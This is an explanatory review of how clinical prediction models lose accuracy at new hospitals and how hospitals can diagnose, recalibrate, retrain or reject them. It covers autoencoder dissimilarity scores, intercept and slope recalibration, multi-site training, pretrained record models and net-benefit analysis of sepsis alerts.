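Weighting and membership models produce one figure for a whole hospital, but a prediction model may work for most of the hospital's patients and fail for a few. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring how much each patient differs from the training population with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. Because the autoencoder learns only from the developer's patients, it reconstructs the records of similar patients well and those of unusual patients badly. The reconstruction error is the patient's dissimilarity score.

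The developer can train the autoencoder once and give it to any hospital without sharing patient records. A membership model must be refitted for each new hospital using both sets of records. The usual membership model is also linear, and in a simulation it sometimes gave points higher similarity scores the further they were from the training data.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the method on predictions of death within 30 days of a procedure that replaces a heart valve through a blood vessel. Their data covered 10,693 patients, of whom 3.3% died, from the five Dutch hospitals with the most patients in a national registry. For each hospital in turn, they fitted a logistic regression to patients from the other four, then tested it on held-out patients from those four and on patients from the fifth. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the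 predicted risk and the outcome.

The model did worse than in the internal test when the new hospital was hospital 1, 3, 4 or 5. After weighting, the gap shrank or vanished at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, where most of the loss came from differences between patients. A clear gap remained at hospital 5.

Hospital 5's death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. The researchers suggest that patients there had a different risk from patients with the same recorded characteristics at the other hospitals. Weighting cannot correct for this because it uses only the inputs. But the hospital had only about 45 deaths, so chance could explain part of the difference.

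They then classed a patient at a new hospital as dissimilar if the patient's score exceeded that of 90% of the developer's patients. The error was markedly higher for dissimilar patients than for the rest at all five hospitals. Few patients were dissimilar at hospitals 2 and 3, so the researchers would allow the model there if software flagged those patients and withheld their predictions. At hospitals 1, 4 and 5, a substantial share of patients were dissimilar, so they recommend adapting the model before using it.

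The model may be no worse for unusual patients, despite the higher error. Even a correct prediction has a larger Brier score when the risk is closer to 50%. Its average score is about 0.01 for a true risk of 1% and 0.24 for a true risk of 40%. If the dissimilar patients were also sicker, a perfect model would still have a higher error for them. AUROC also differed between the groups, but it depends on case mix too. Calculating the case-mix benchmark within each group would help show whether the model is worse for unusual patients. The method's results so far come from one procedure in one country.

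### From symptom to likely cause

The pattern of a loss in accuracy often suggests its cause. The table lists at least two possible explanations for each symptom, and the last column gives a check that can help decide between them.

| Symptom in the local test | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC is lower but predicted risks are still right | Patients are more alike | Compare the AUROC with the case-mix benchmark |
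| Predicted risks are too high for everyone | The condition is rarer, or the hospital counts fewer patients as cases | Count the cases again under the developer's outcome definition |
| Predictions are too extreme (calibration slope below 1) | The developer overfitted the model, or the inputs matter less here | Ask for the slope in the developer's internal validation |
| Loss in one ward | The ward has different patients, or its staff record an input differently | Calculate the benchmark for that ward, and count blank entries by ward |
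| Loss only when the test stops before treatment | The model relies on doctors' orders, or early prediction is harder | Compare it with a simple model that uses no orders |
| Loss only on one scanner | The model responds to features of the image that come from the machine, or sicker patients use that scanner | Match patients across scanners, then edit the images |

*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* gives an example of uniform over-prediction. The model predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. It ranked patients about as well at a new site as at the developer's, with an AUROC of 0.718 among 100 patients compared with 0.708 originally. The calibration slope stayed close to 1, but the intercept was −1.04, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 26%. The condition was less common at the new site. With 25 cases there, the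 confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.58 to 0.83, so the test could have missed a real loss of ranking ability.

Researchers found the same pattern in a much larger study in Norway. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested the Framingham model, an American score for predicting high blood pressure, on 17,852 people. It ranked them by risk about as well as new models built on Norwegian data, but it overestimated their risk. Recalibration fixed this without affecting the ranking, and the repair is usually simple when predictions are wrong by a constant amount.

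Some failures have nothing to do with the new hospital. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* (2026) describes models that predict death in intensive care, which researchers moved between two American datasets without changing the threshold. On the new dataset, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) flagged very few of the patients who died, but it had also done so in internal validation. A hospital should therefore ask the developer for the model's sensitivity at the chosen threshold in internal validation before looking for a local cause.

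### Can statistics identify the cause?

Researchers have known for decades that diagnostic models do badly at new sites. In 1961 Homer Warner built a probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, the first according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024). It failed on outside data. Twenty years later the physician Tim de Dombal doubted that data from one site could ever produce a diagnostic program that worked at others.

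Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of lost accuracy into two kinds. Developers can prevent the experimental ones, which include overfitting, leaks of information into the training data, mismatched definitions, and using a model to answer a question it was not built for. The paper's example of the last is a 1997 model that predicted which pneumonia patients would survive in hospital. Researchers wanted to use it to choose patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low predicted risk because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. At home, without that care, they would have been in more danger than most.

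The other causes of failure are inherent in how hospitals produce data. Diseases have different causes in different places, and staff differ in how they choose, time and record tests. Lasko and colleagues argue that these differences probably explain many failures, and that a powerful model will learn a site's processes along with the disease. They do not regard this as cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an image and why.

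Several studies fit this view. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, six sites shared a data format but each used a different set of codes for the antibiotic vancomycin. Only the training site's coding gave the model a strong enough signal. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* reports that a model lost accuracy when moved between two hospitals, until the researchers accounted for differences in how staff recorded the progress of labour. These cases show that local processes can cause a failure, but not how often they do. Lasko and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no experiment that has measured how much each of the two kinds of cause contributes.

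It is also unclear how far a hospital can identify the cause from its own results. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that this depends partly on whether the model's inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new hospital may have older patients, but a patient of a given age and cholesterol level has the same risk there as at the original hospital. Calibration therefore holds while AUROC changes, as in the example of the three risk groups.

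A diagnostic model usually works from effects back to causes, such as from chest pain to a current heart attack. If heart attacks are more common at the new hospital, the patients who have one still look the same, so AUROC stays stable but calibration gets worse. Van Amsterdam concludes that a lower AUROC should be expected when a prognostic model moves to a hospital with a different case mix, but that a marked change in its calibration deserves investigation. For a diagnostic model, a change in calibration should be expected, and a marked change in AUROC deserves investigation. If neither measure changes, the two hospitals were probably too similar for the test to prove much.

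He checked the theory against the cardiovascular tests that Wessler and colleagues had collected. Of these, 1,170 tests of 342 models had the necessary data. The AUROC did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

The rule is also hard to apply to sepsis scores. Age contributes to sepsis, while fever and a high lactate level result from it, so a score that uses all three has no single causal direction. The rule also assumes that hospitals differ only in their patients. If staff at one hospital order lactate tests more often or record oxygen in a different field, both AUROC and calibration can change.

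Statistics from a test at a new hospital may not show why accuracy fell. Suppose a sepsis score predicts 100 cases at each of three hospitals, and each records 50. At the first, sepsis is half as common as predicted. At the second, staff take too few blood cultures, so half the cases never meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The third uses a stricter definition. All three could have the same AUROC and calibration intercept, and the case-mix benchmark would not distinguish them either.

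Halving the predicted risks would be right at the first hospital. At the second, it would lower the scores of patients with sepsis that staff already miss. At the third, it would be right only if the stricter definition matches the patients whom doctors want to treat. To tell which case applies, a hospital can compare its outcome definition with the developer's and have clinicians read the records of high-scoring patients not labeled as having sepsis.

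## Adapting a model to a hospital, and training it on many

A hospital that knows why a model lost accuracy can choose a repair. The table lists repairs roughly in order of how many local patients they need, from fewest to most. Moving the threshold and shifting the intercept each require the hospital to estimate one number from its own records, and the later repairs require more. The last option is to reject the model, when no practical repair would work.

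| Repair | What the hospital estimates from its own patients | Can it change the AUROC? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the alert threshold | One cut-off | No |
| Shift the intercept | One number | No |
| Adjust the intercept and slope | Two numbers | No |
| Re-estimate some weights | One number for each weight | Yes |
| Retrain | Every weight or every tree | Yes |
| Reject | Nothing further | – |

The hospital should measure the unchanged model's performance before trying any of these adaptations. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, repeats this rule from an earlier guideline.

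### Moving the threshold and shifting the intercept

A hospital can change the alert threshold without changing the model. If a threshold that caught 60% of cases at the developer's hospital catches only 40% locally, the hospital can lower it until it catches 60% again, though this will also cause more false alerts. Changing the threshold is often enough for a sepsis alert, where staff never see the predicted risk.

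It isn't enough when doctors act on the risk itself. If the predictions are too high or too low for everyone, the hospital can shift the intercept, which is the constant b₀ in a logistic regression. The log-odds of a risk p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the formula is:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

The hospital estimates *a* by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients, with the weight of the original log-odds fixed at 1 and no other free parameters. *A Return-to-Work Prognostic Model for Orthopaedic Trauma Patients (WORRK)* uses this method to adapt a model that predicts which patients will still be off work after an injury, because the share still off work differs at 3, 12 and 24 months.

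Suppose a model's predicted risks average 10% at a new hospital, but only 5% of patients have the condition. If all the predictions were equal, their log-odds would need to fall by about 0.75, from −2.20 to −2.94. Lowering every patient's log-odds by this amount multiplies their odds by 0.47. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.20, which corresponds to a risk of 17%.

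Real predictions vary between patients, which changes the answer slightly. If half the patients had a predicted risk of 2% and half had 18%, the average would still be 10%, but the shift would be −0.79 and the 30% risk would become 16%. The regression accounts for this automatically.

Shifting the intercept moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same. If the shift lowers a predicted risk of 30% to 17%, an alert at 17% flags exactly the patients that an alert at 30% flagged before. A hospital that shows staff only alerts could therefore get the same result by moving the threshold.

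An intercept shift is enough only if the spread of the predictions is already right. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* illustrates this at two hospitals with limited resources. The researchers lowered the intercept from −32.888 to −34.393 at the first hospital and to −34.201 at the second, which multiplied the odds by 0.22 and 0.27. At the second hospital the calibration slope was already 1.00, and a Hosmer-Lemeshow test found no misfit after the shift. At the first the slope was 0.72, and the test still found misfit. Riley and colleagues advise against this test, but here its results agree with the slopes.

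A hospital that knows its own prevalence can also shift the intercept without any patient records, using the odds formula given earlier for a move from 7% to 2% prevalence. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *ARMD-Predict*, using models that estimate whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic before laboratory results are available. They trained the models on records from three US academic health systems, applied them to a fourth, and adjusted the predictions to the fourth system's rate of antibiotic resistance.

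In five of the 20 combinations of model and site, the local resistance rate differed from the training data by at least 3 percentage points. In those five, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.061 to 0.037, though one did not improve. In a simulated hospital with 40% resistance, the median gap fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The researchers used the true resistance rate among the test patients, but a real hospital would have to estimate it from older records. The method also assumes that patients with a resistant infection look the same at every hospital.

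### Adjusting the slope

Predictions can also be too extreme, so that high risks are too high and low risks are too low. Logistic recalibration corrects this by adding a second number, the slope *b*:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

A slope below 1 moves the predictions closer together. The table continues the example with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept chosen so that a 10% risk still becomes 5%.

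| Original risk | Intercept only (a = −0.75) | Intercept and slope (a = −1.19, b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 17% | 13% |
| 60% | 41% | 30% |

The two corrections agree for a typical patient and differ by 11 percentage points for the patient at highest risk. Neither changes the ranking, because any positive slope keeps patients in the same order. If the fitted slope is close to zero, the model's ranking is nearly worthless at this hospital, and if it is negative, patients the model ranks as higher risk tend to be at lower risk.

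Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can correct a curve of almost any shape, but it needs more patients because it estimates a separate value for each step.

Even the intercept is uncertain in a small sample. If 5% of patients have the condition, a shift of −0.75 estimated from 100 patients has a 95% confidence interval of about −1.65 to 0.15, so the hospital could not be sure that the model needed correcting. With 2,000 patients, the interval would be about −0.95 to −0.55. Estimating the slope takes more data, as in Riley and colleagues' COVID-19 example.

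Recalibration can make a good model worse. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) warns that unnecessary recalibration adds variation, and suggests formally testing whether the model needs it. If a perfectly calibrated model were recalibrated on 100 patients at 5% prevalence, chance alone would typically multiply or divide every patient's predicted odds by about 1.6.

Recalibration can fail when the local sample is very small, because every patient in it may have the same outcome. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes a simulation that recalibrates models with 100 or 500 local patients and counts samples with only one outcome as failures. At 3% prevalence, about one in 21 samples of 100 patients would contain no cases.

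### What recalibration cannot mend

Suppose the invented X-ray model that detects only the hospital gives every image at a new site a 40% risk of pneumonia. If 5% of patients there have pneumonia, an intercept shift changes every prediction to 5%. The model is then perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUROC is still 0.5. Good calibration after recalibration is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

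Recalibration also does not fix a model that ranks patients poorly. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* tested a model that predicts infection in children with cancer who have a fever and a low white cell count. At a threshold of 10%, the model caught 90% of the infections but also flagged 87% of the children without one. Adjusting the intercept did not meaningfully change these figures.

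The researchers also reset the slope for each group of patients, but took a single intercept from all the groups combined. The model still predicted, on average, 1.44 times as many infections as occurred (confidence interval 0.83 to 2.05). The true average error could have been small, but the ratio varied widely between groups, so an average intercept from other hospitals is a poor substitute for a local one.

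### Re-estimating some of the weights

If an input has a different meaning at the new hospital, its weight has to change. The *clustered data* guideline says that simple updates struggle when the effects of inputs differ between places and the calibration plot shows different errors at different levels of risk. The hospital can then add a correction for each affected input:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

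In the earlier lactate example, having a result was a sign of sepsis at one hospital but not at another, where nurses measured lactate in everyone on arrival. If the model adds 1.2 to the log-odds of any patient with a result, subtracting 1.2 from those patients' log-odds at the second hospital would remove that effect. If some patients there had no result because they arrived before the policy began, this correction would also change the ranking of patients, and the AUROC could rise.

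Overfitting is another reason to change the weights. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* argues that an intercept shift is typically not enough when the original model was built from a small sample. In that study, a procedure that used significance tests to choose between updating methods selected a complete refit, although refitting made only a minor difference to accuracy. Such tests can thus lead to more change than the benefit justifies, especially in a large sample.

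The hospital can also add new inputs. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* rejected this option because adding inputs is much like developing a new model, which would need its own external validation. Re-estimating weights calls for similar caution. The hospital needs to test the updated model on patients it did not use for the update.

Even recalibration can easily go wrong in this way. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues fitted two kinds of correction on one group of patients, then used the test group both to choose between those corrections and no correction and to measure the calibration error. For models trained only on Stanford's records, the median error fell from 0.32 to 0.014. The researchers call these estimates optimistic.

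### Overfitting at small hospitals

The main danger of re-estimating weights at a small hospital is overfitting. If one in ten patients has the outcome, a hospital with data on 200 patients has 20 cases. Refitting a model with 82 inputs means estimating 82 weights from those 20 cases, and many of the weights will reflect chance.

One solution is to let the local data move the weights only part of the way from the outside model's values. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested this on records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. For a linear model, they chose the weights β that minimise:

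Σ (outcome − prediction)² + α × Σ (β − β from the outside model)²

The first sum runs over local patients and rewards a close fit to them. The second penalises each weight for differing from its value in the outside model. A very large α leaves the outside model unchanged, and an α of zero produces a purely local model. The researchers chose α by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on most of the local patients and testing it on the rest.

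For models made of decision trees, the researchers kept each tree's questions, such as whether creatinine is above 2, and updated only the values at the ends of the branches. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and the value estimated from local patients. If the old value is 0.50 and has a weight of 80%, and the local estimate is 0.20, the new value is 0.44. A branch that no local patient reaches keeps its old value.

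*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compared intensive care models built on data from a Dresden university hospital and from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Models of low and medium complexity transferred significantly better between the two hospitals than highly complex ones, and needed substantially less local data to predict well.

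### Outside models against local ones

How many patients a hospital needs before its own model beats an outside one depends on how unusual the hospital is. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital, using data from half of 46 American hospitals. They then took the largest of the remaining hospitals and set aside 500 of its patients for testing. They used the hospital's other patients, adding 200 at a time, to compare recalibrating the outside model with fitting a new one from scratch.

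The outside model had an AUROC of 0.849 throughout, since recalibration cannot change AUROC. The local model started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 after 2,400 patients. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern. The comparison favours the outside model, though, because all 46 hospitals belonged to one telemedicine programme and the models had no information about treatment, which is one of the things that differ most between hospitals.

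Londschien and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger samples and found three stages as the number of local patients grows. With very few, a hospital does best using the outside model unchanged. With more, it does best refitting that model to its own patients. With enough, it does best training a new model on local data alone.

For five of the six main databases, the outside model was as accurate as a local model trained on roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the database and the task. Outside data stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. An intensive care unit that admits 1,000 patients a year would need between 18 months and 15 years of records to train a local model that matches the outside one.

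At a Chinese children's hospital, by contrast, the outside data helped predict two blood test results, lactate and creatinine, only about as much as data from 100 local patients would have. This is an extreme case because the main databases consist almost entirely of adults, but it shows that an outside model helps little at a hospital whose patients it was not built for.

A hospital can also use a local model to judge an external one, even if it doesn't plan to use the local model itself. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained a sepsis model on data from many American hospitals and applied it to the Boston database. Its AUROC was 0.749 on its own data and 0.769 in Boston, which suggested no loss in performance, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting a local model's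 AUROC alongside every external test if the sample is large enough.

### Training on several hospitals at once

Developers can try to prevent the loss of accuracy by training on data from several hospitals. A pattern that holds at several hospitals is more likely to hold at the next one, and practices peculiar to one hospital influence the model less. Pooling data carries a risk if disease is much more common at some of the hospitals, because the model can then gain accuracy by recognising the hospital, as Zech's pneumonia network could.

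Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in intensive care, using 311,400 stays from four databases (one Dutch, one Swiss and two American) to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. AUROC fell by up to 0.21 when a model trained on one database was tested on another. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best model trained on a single database.

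This is useful because a developer cannot know in advance which hospital's data will suit a new customer, and with pooling it doesn't have to choose. But the pooled models often overestimated risk at the new hospital, which would still have to recalibrate them.

Pooling also restricts a model's inputs, a drawback that AUROC comparisons between pooled models don't measure. Hospitals record different data, so a simple pooled model can use only the inputs they all share. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues kept 610 of 677 candidate inputs. One of their four health systems had no vital signs in its data, so none of the models they released uses temperature, pulse or blood pressure.

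### Removing site information and looking for stable patterns

The simplest way to make a model rely less on the hospital is to leave the hospital's name out of its inputs. In *ARMD-Predict*, this changed AUROC by a median of less than 0.001. The models may still have relied on the hospital, though, because patterns in the other inputs could identify it.

Stronger methods aim to remove information about the hospital from the model's internal features. In adversarial training, the developer trains a second network to identify the hospital from those features, and penalises the main model whenever the second network succeeds. Correlation alignment (CORAL) encourages the features to have similar averages and correlations at every hospital. Both methods have a weakness when hospitals have different patients. If one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, making their features look alike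 can also remove signs of pneumonia.

Other methods change the training objective rather than the features. GroupDRO gives more weight to the hospital where the model's error is currently highest. VREx penalises differences in error between hospitals. MLDG repeatedly treats one training hospital as if it were new and trains the model so that updates from the other hospitals also reduce error there. Fishr matches the variance of per-patient gradients across hospitals.

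Rockenschaub and colleagues compared ordinary pooled training with all of these methods except adversarial training. The table gives the AUROC for predicting kidney injury in the database left out of each model's training.

| Training method | Dutch database | Swiss database | US multi-hospital database | Boston database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
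| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx gained 0.07 on the Swiss data but lost 0.05 to 0.15 on the others, so a test on the Swiss data alone would have made it look successful. GroupDRO was the only method that never did significantly worse than ordinary pooling, but it did significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons across the three outcomes. The significance level was a lenient 0.1, at which chance alone could produce about one significant difference in 12 comparisons.

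*ARMD-Predict* (2026) found no benefit from GroupDRO at Mass General Brigham, where the median AUROC was 0.711 with GroupDRO and 0.720 with ordinary pooling. Mass General Brigham had also supplied training data, so this comparison does not show how GroupDRO would perform at a new hospital.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that three training databases may be too few for a method to identify which patterns are stable. If so, the methods could do better with more hospitals, but ordinary pooling also improves as hospitals are added, so it is unclear when the more complex methods would be worth using.

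The most encouraging evidence comes from anchor regression, which Londschien and colleagues applied to their nine databases. Their reasoning starts from the drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be the same everywhere. The link between the drugs and death depends on which patients doctors give them to, and so varies between hospitals. Anchor regression tries to avoid relying on patterns of the second kind by minimising:

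Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ n × (average error in the database)²

The first sum runs over patients, and the second runs over databases, each with n patients. If γ is 1, this is ordinary pooled training. A larger γ penalizes a model more for predicting too high in one database and too low in another.

For predicting creatinine, the tree version of the method lowered the squared error by about 1% at four of the new databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. At some databases, a purely local model would have needed about twice as many patients to match these small gains. Not every result was positive, and the gains depend on choosing γ well. Cross-validation on the training databases usually picked a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. A developer who doesn't know which hospital will use the model next may therefore miss much of the benefit at the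 hospitals where it would be largest.

### Models pretrained on very large sets of records

A pretrained record model is a foundation model trained on health records instead of images. Developers turn each patient's record into a sequence of events, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and drug orders, and train the model to fill in hidden events or predict the next ones (Zheng, 2026, *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*). A hospital then fits a small classifier to the model's embeddings for the condition it wants to predict. The classifier has few weights, so it needs few local cases. The hospital can also fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on local records.

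*PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) encodes each measurement with its name, value, unit and time, so it does not have to force every hospital's records onto the same hourly grid. This design can ease the problem of mismatched inputs.

In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) adapted a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to data from a children's hospital in Toronto and to the Boston database. Across eight prediction tasks, the adapted model matched tree-based models trained on all the available local data, and it did better when there were few labelled local patients. This is a good result for a hospital with little data, but a hospital with plenty has little reason to switch.

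Intensive care studies have reached similar conclusions. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) pretrained a model on several databases, fine-tuned it on increasing numbers of Swiss patients, and concluded that small and medium-sized hospitals benefit most. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) found that pretrained models outperformed models trained from scratch mainly when there were fewer than 5,000 local patients.

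Pretrained models still need local data. In *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025), a model moved to a second health system predicted intensive care admission and the start of mechanical ventilation poorly until the researchers fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on 5% of the local training data helped substantially, but some gaps remained. Both outcomes are staff decisions, and the researchers note that they depend on hospital policy and free beds. These may not appear in the record, and training on more patients from other hospitals would not help a model predict how many beds are free.

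The largest intensive care model so far may be ICareFM, which its developers trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that it consistently outperformed conventional models, including at hospitals outside its training data. Londschien and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ICareFM, write that matching its performance at a new hospital would take training data from several thousand local patients. They found a similar number for their own, much simpler tree models. They also cite the ICareFM team's estimate that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data, which implies that each additional hospital helps less than the last.

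Zheng cites a review of 84 models pretrained on medical records, which concluded that most developers had tested them on tasks that reveal little about how useful they are to health systems. He also warns that pretraining on raw records can build a hospital's recording habits into the model and pass them on to every classifier later built on it. Pretrained image models have the same weakness.

### One general model or one for each hospital

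The best argument for a general model is that most hospitals are too small to train a good model of their own. In Johnson's study, 2,400 patients were not enough for a local model to match the general one, and many hospitals have fewer cases of a given condition than that. Pooling data from many hospitals also supplies more examples of rare conditions. A single model is easier to check, because every external test evaluates the same product. If each hospital trains its own version, a good result at one is weaker evidence about the next. The published tests of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model have this problem, since each of the four health systems had tuned it to its own data.

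The best argument for local models is that a hospital's routines contain useful information that a general model has to discard or get wrong. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that predictions of death within a group of American hospitals improved when they included information about which measurements staff had taken. The advantage shrank when the researchers deleted half of the measurements to imitate a hospital that records less, and returned when they recalibrated on records thinned in the same way. The gain was small, but it suggests that information about testing habits can improve predictions if the model learns those habits at the hospital where it will be used. Hospitals with tens of thousands of patients of their own also have little to gain from outside data.

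A model trained on a hospital's own records also learns to repeat the hospital's mistakes, and more local data cannot fix this. If staff often miss sepsis in older patients, the model will learn to give those patients low scores. A general model trained at hospitals that recognise sepsis better could flag them, but a test against the local records would count those alerts as false.

Some hospitals can also choose among several published models that predict the same outcome. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied six groups of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models on each group and tested them on the others. Calibration was worse when the two groups differed more.

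They then compared two strategies. A developer can aim for the best model on average by giving more weight to training patients who are typical of those in published studies, which improved calibration in most cases and had little effect on how well the model ranked patients. A hospital can instead pick the model whose original patients had an outcome rate closest to its own, which requires only one figure from each published model. The difference in outcome rates correlated with the calibration error at 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. But an intercept shift can correct most of the error caused by a different outcome rate, so a hospital with enough patients to recalibrate should give more weight to how well each model ranks its patients.

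For most hospitals, the evidence favours a model trained on many sites, with as few parameters as necessary re-estimated on local data. A small hospital usually has only enough data to set a new threshold and perhaps a new intercept. A medium-sized one can refit the weights while holding them close to the outside model's. Training from scratch makes sense for very large hospitals and for those with unusual patients, such as children's hospitals. The sample sizes behind this advice come almost entirely from intensive care, where staff measure each patient far more often than on a ward, so the number of patients a local model needs to outperform an outside one may be quite different for other conditions.

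A hospital should reject the model if refitting its weights still gives a poor AUROC, because the inputs then carry too little information there. It should also reject a model that depends on a shortcut the developer can't remove, or one whose repair needs more patients than the hospital can collect. A hospital with 40 adult encounters a day would need about two years and five months to collect the 35,000 that Epic recommends for training version 2. By then the hospital's laboratory, record system and patients may all have changed, so the early records may no longer match current ones.

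## Deciding whether to switch a model on, and checking it afterwards

A model that passes its local test, with or without repairs, may still not be worth switching on. Whether it is depends on how the harm of a false alert compares with the benefit of a true one, which accuracy figures do not include. Net benefit combines accuracy and this comparison in a single number.

### Calculating net benefit

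The hospital first chooses t, the lowest risk at which its staff would want to act. For a sepsis alert, acting might mean sending a nurse to examine the patient. If staff would examine up to ten patients to find one with sepsis, t is one in ten, or 10%. They accept nine wasted checks for each useful one, so a wasted check costs one-ninth of what a useful check is worth. That fraction is t / (1 − t), and the formula is:

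net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. A net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding ten cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts.

In the 2021 Michigan study, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model flagged 843 stays with sepsis and 6,128 without it, out of 38,455. At a threshold t of 8%, t / (1 − t) is 0.087, so the net benefit is 0.0219 − 0.1594 × 0.087 = 0.0081, or 8.1 net true positives per 1,000 stays.

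The alert has to do better than two policies that need no software. Checking nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Checking everybody finds all 2,552 cases but wastes 35,903 checks.

| t | Most patients staff would check to find one case | Net benefit of the alert, per 1,000 stays | Net benefit of checking everybody, per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 17.0 | 37.5 |
| 6% | 17 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
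| 8% | 12 | 8.1 | −14.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 15% | 7 | −6.2 | −98.4 |

The alert is the best of the three policies only if t is between about 5.4% and 12.1%. The lower limit is the share of unflagged stays that involved sepsis (1,709 of 31,484). Below that, even unflagged patients are worth checking, so the alert only causes staff to miss cases. The upper limit is the positive predictive value (843 of 6,971). Above that, even flagged patients are not worth checking. A hospital would therefore gain from this alert only if the maximum number of patients it would check to find one case is between about 8 and 18.

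The right threshold t depends on what staff do in response to an alert. A nurse's visit takes a few minutes, so t can be low. Antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so a hospital that starts them after an alert needs a higher t.

By the same method, the accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured for version 2 at 60% sensitivity implies that the alert beats both simple policies for t between roughly 2% and 13% at Michigan, 3% and 26% in Oregon, 2% and 25% at Emory, and 1% and 20% at MetroHealth. These ranges are wider than the one for version 1, but the 2021 study defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.

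A decision curve plots net benefit against t. Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for version 2 at Mass General Brigham. The model had a higher net benefit under Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 than under the Adult Sepsis Event, even after they adjusted for how common each outcome was. A hospital should therefore calculate net benefit using the outcome it wants staff to act on.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful net benefit. Bertsimas and colleagues studied surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They applied a model trained at the University of Graz to patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Its predicted risks of recurrence were fairly accurate on average, but almost all of them lay between 20% and 45%. The decision curve largely overlapped with the curve for treating everybody, because the model rarely separated patients who needed different decisions.

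### What net benefit leaves out

The formula gives an alert five minutes before sepsis begins the same weight as one five hours before. A hospital needs to measure warning time separately, ideally against when doctors first acted. At Wong's four health systems, version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

Net benefit also counts an alert as a full true positive when doctors are already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom version 1 flagged at Michigan, only 183 received antibiotics late or not at all. If only these 183 count as true positives, the alert beats both simple policies only for t between about 2.2% and 2.6%. This count is too strict, because an alert might have brought forward treatment for some of the other 660, so the alert's real value lies somewhere between the two calculations.

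Finally, the net benefit formula gives every false alert the same weight, whether a nurse receives one in a shift or thirty. Staff who receive many may start to ignore them. If they ignored half of all alerts at random, the true and false positives they act on would both halve, and so would the net benefit, but the model's AUROC and positive predictive value would stay the same.

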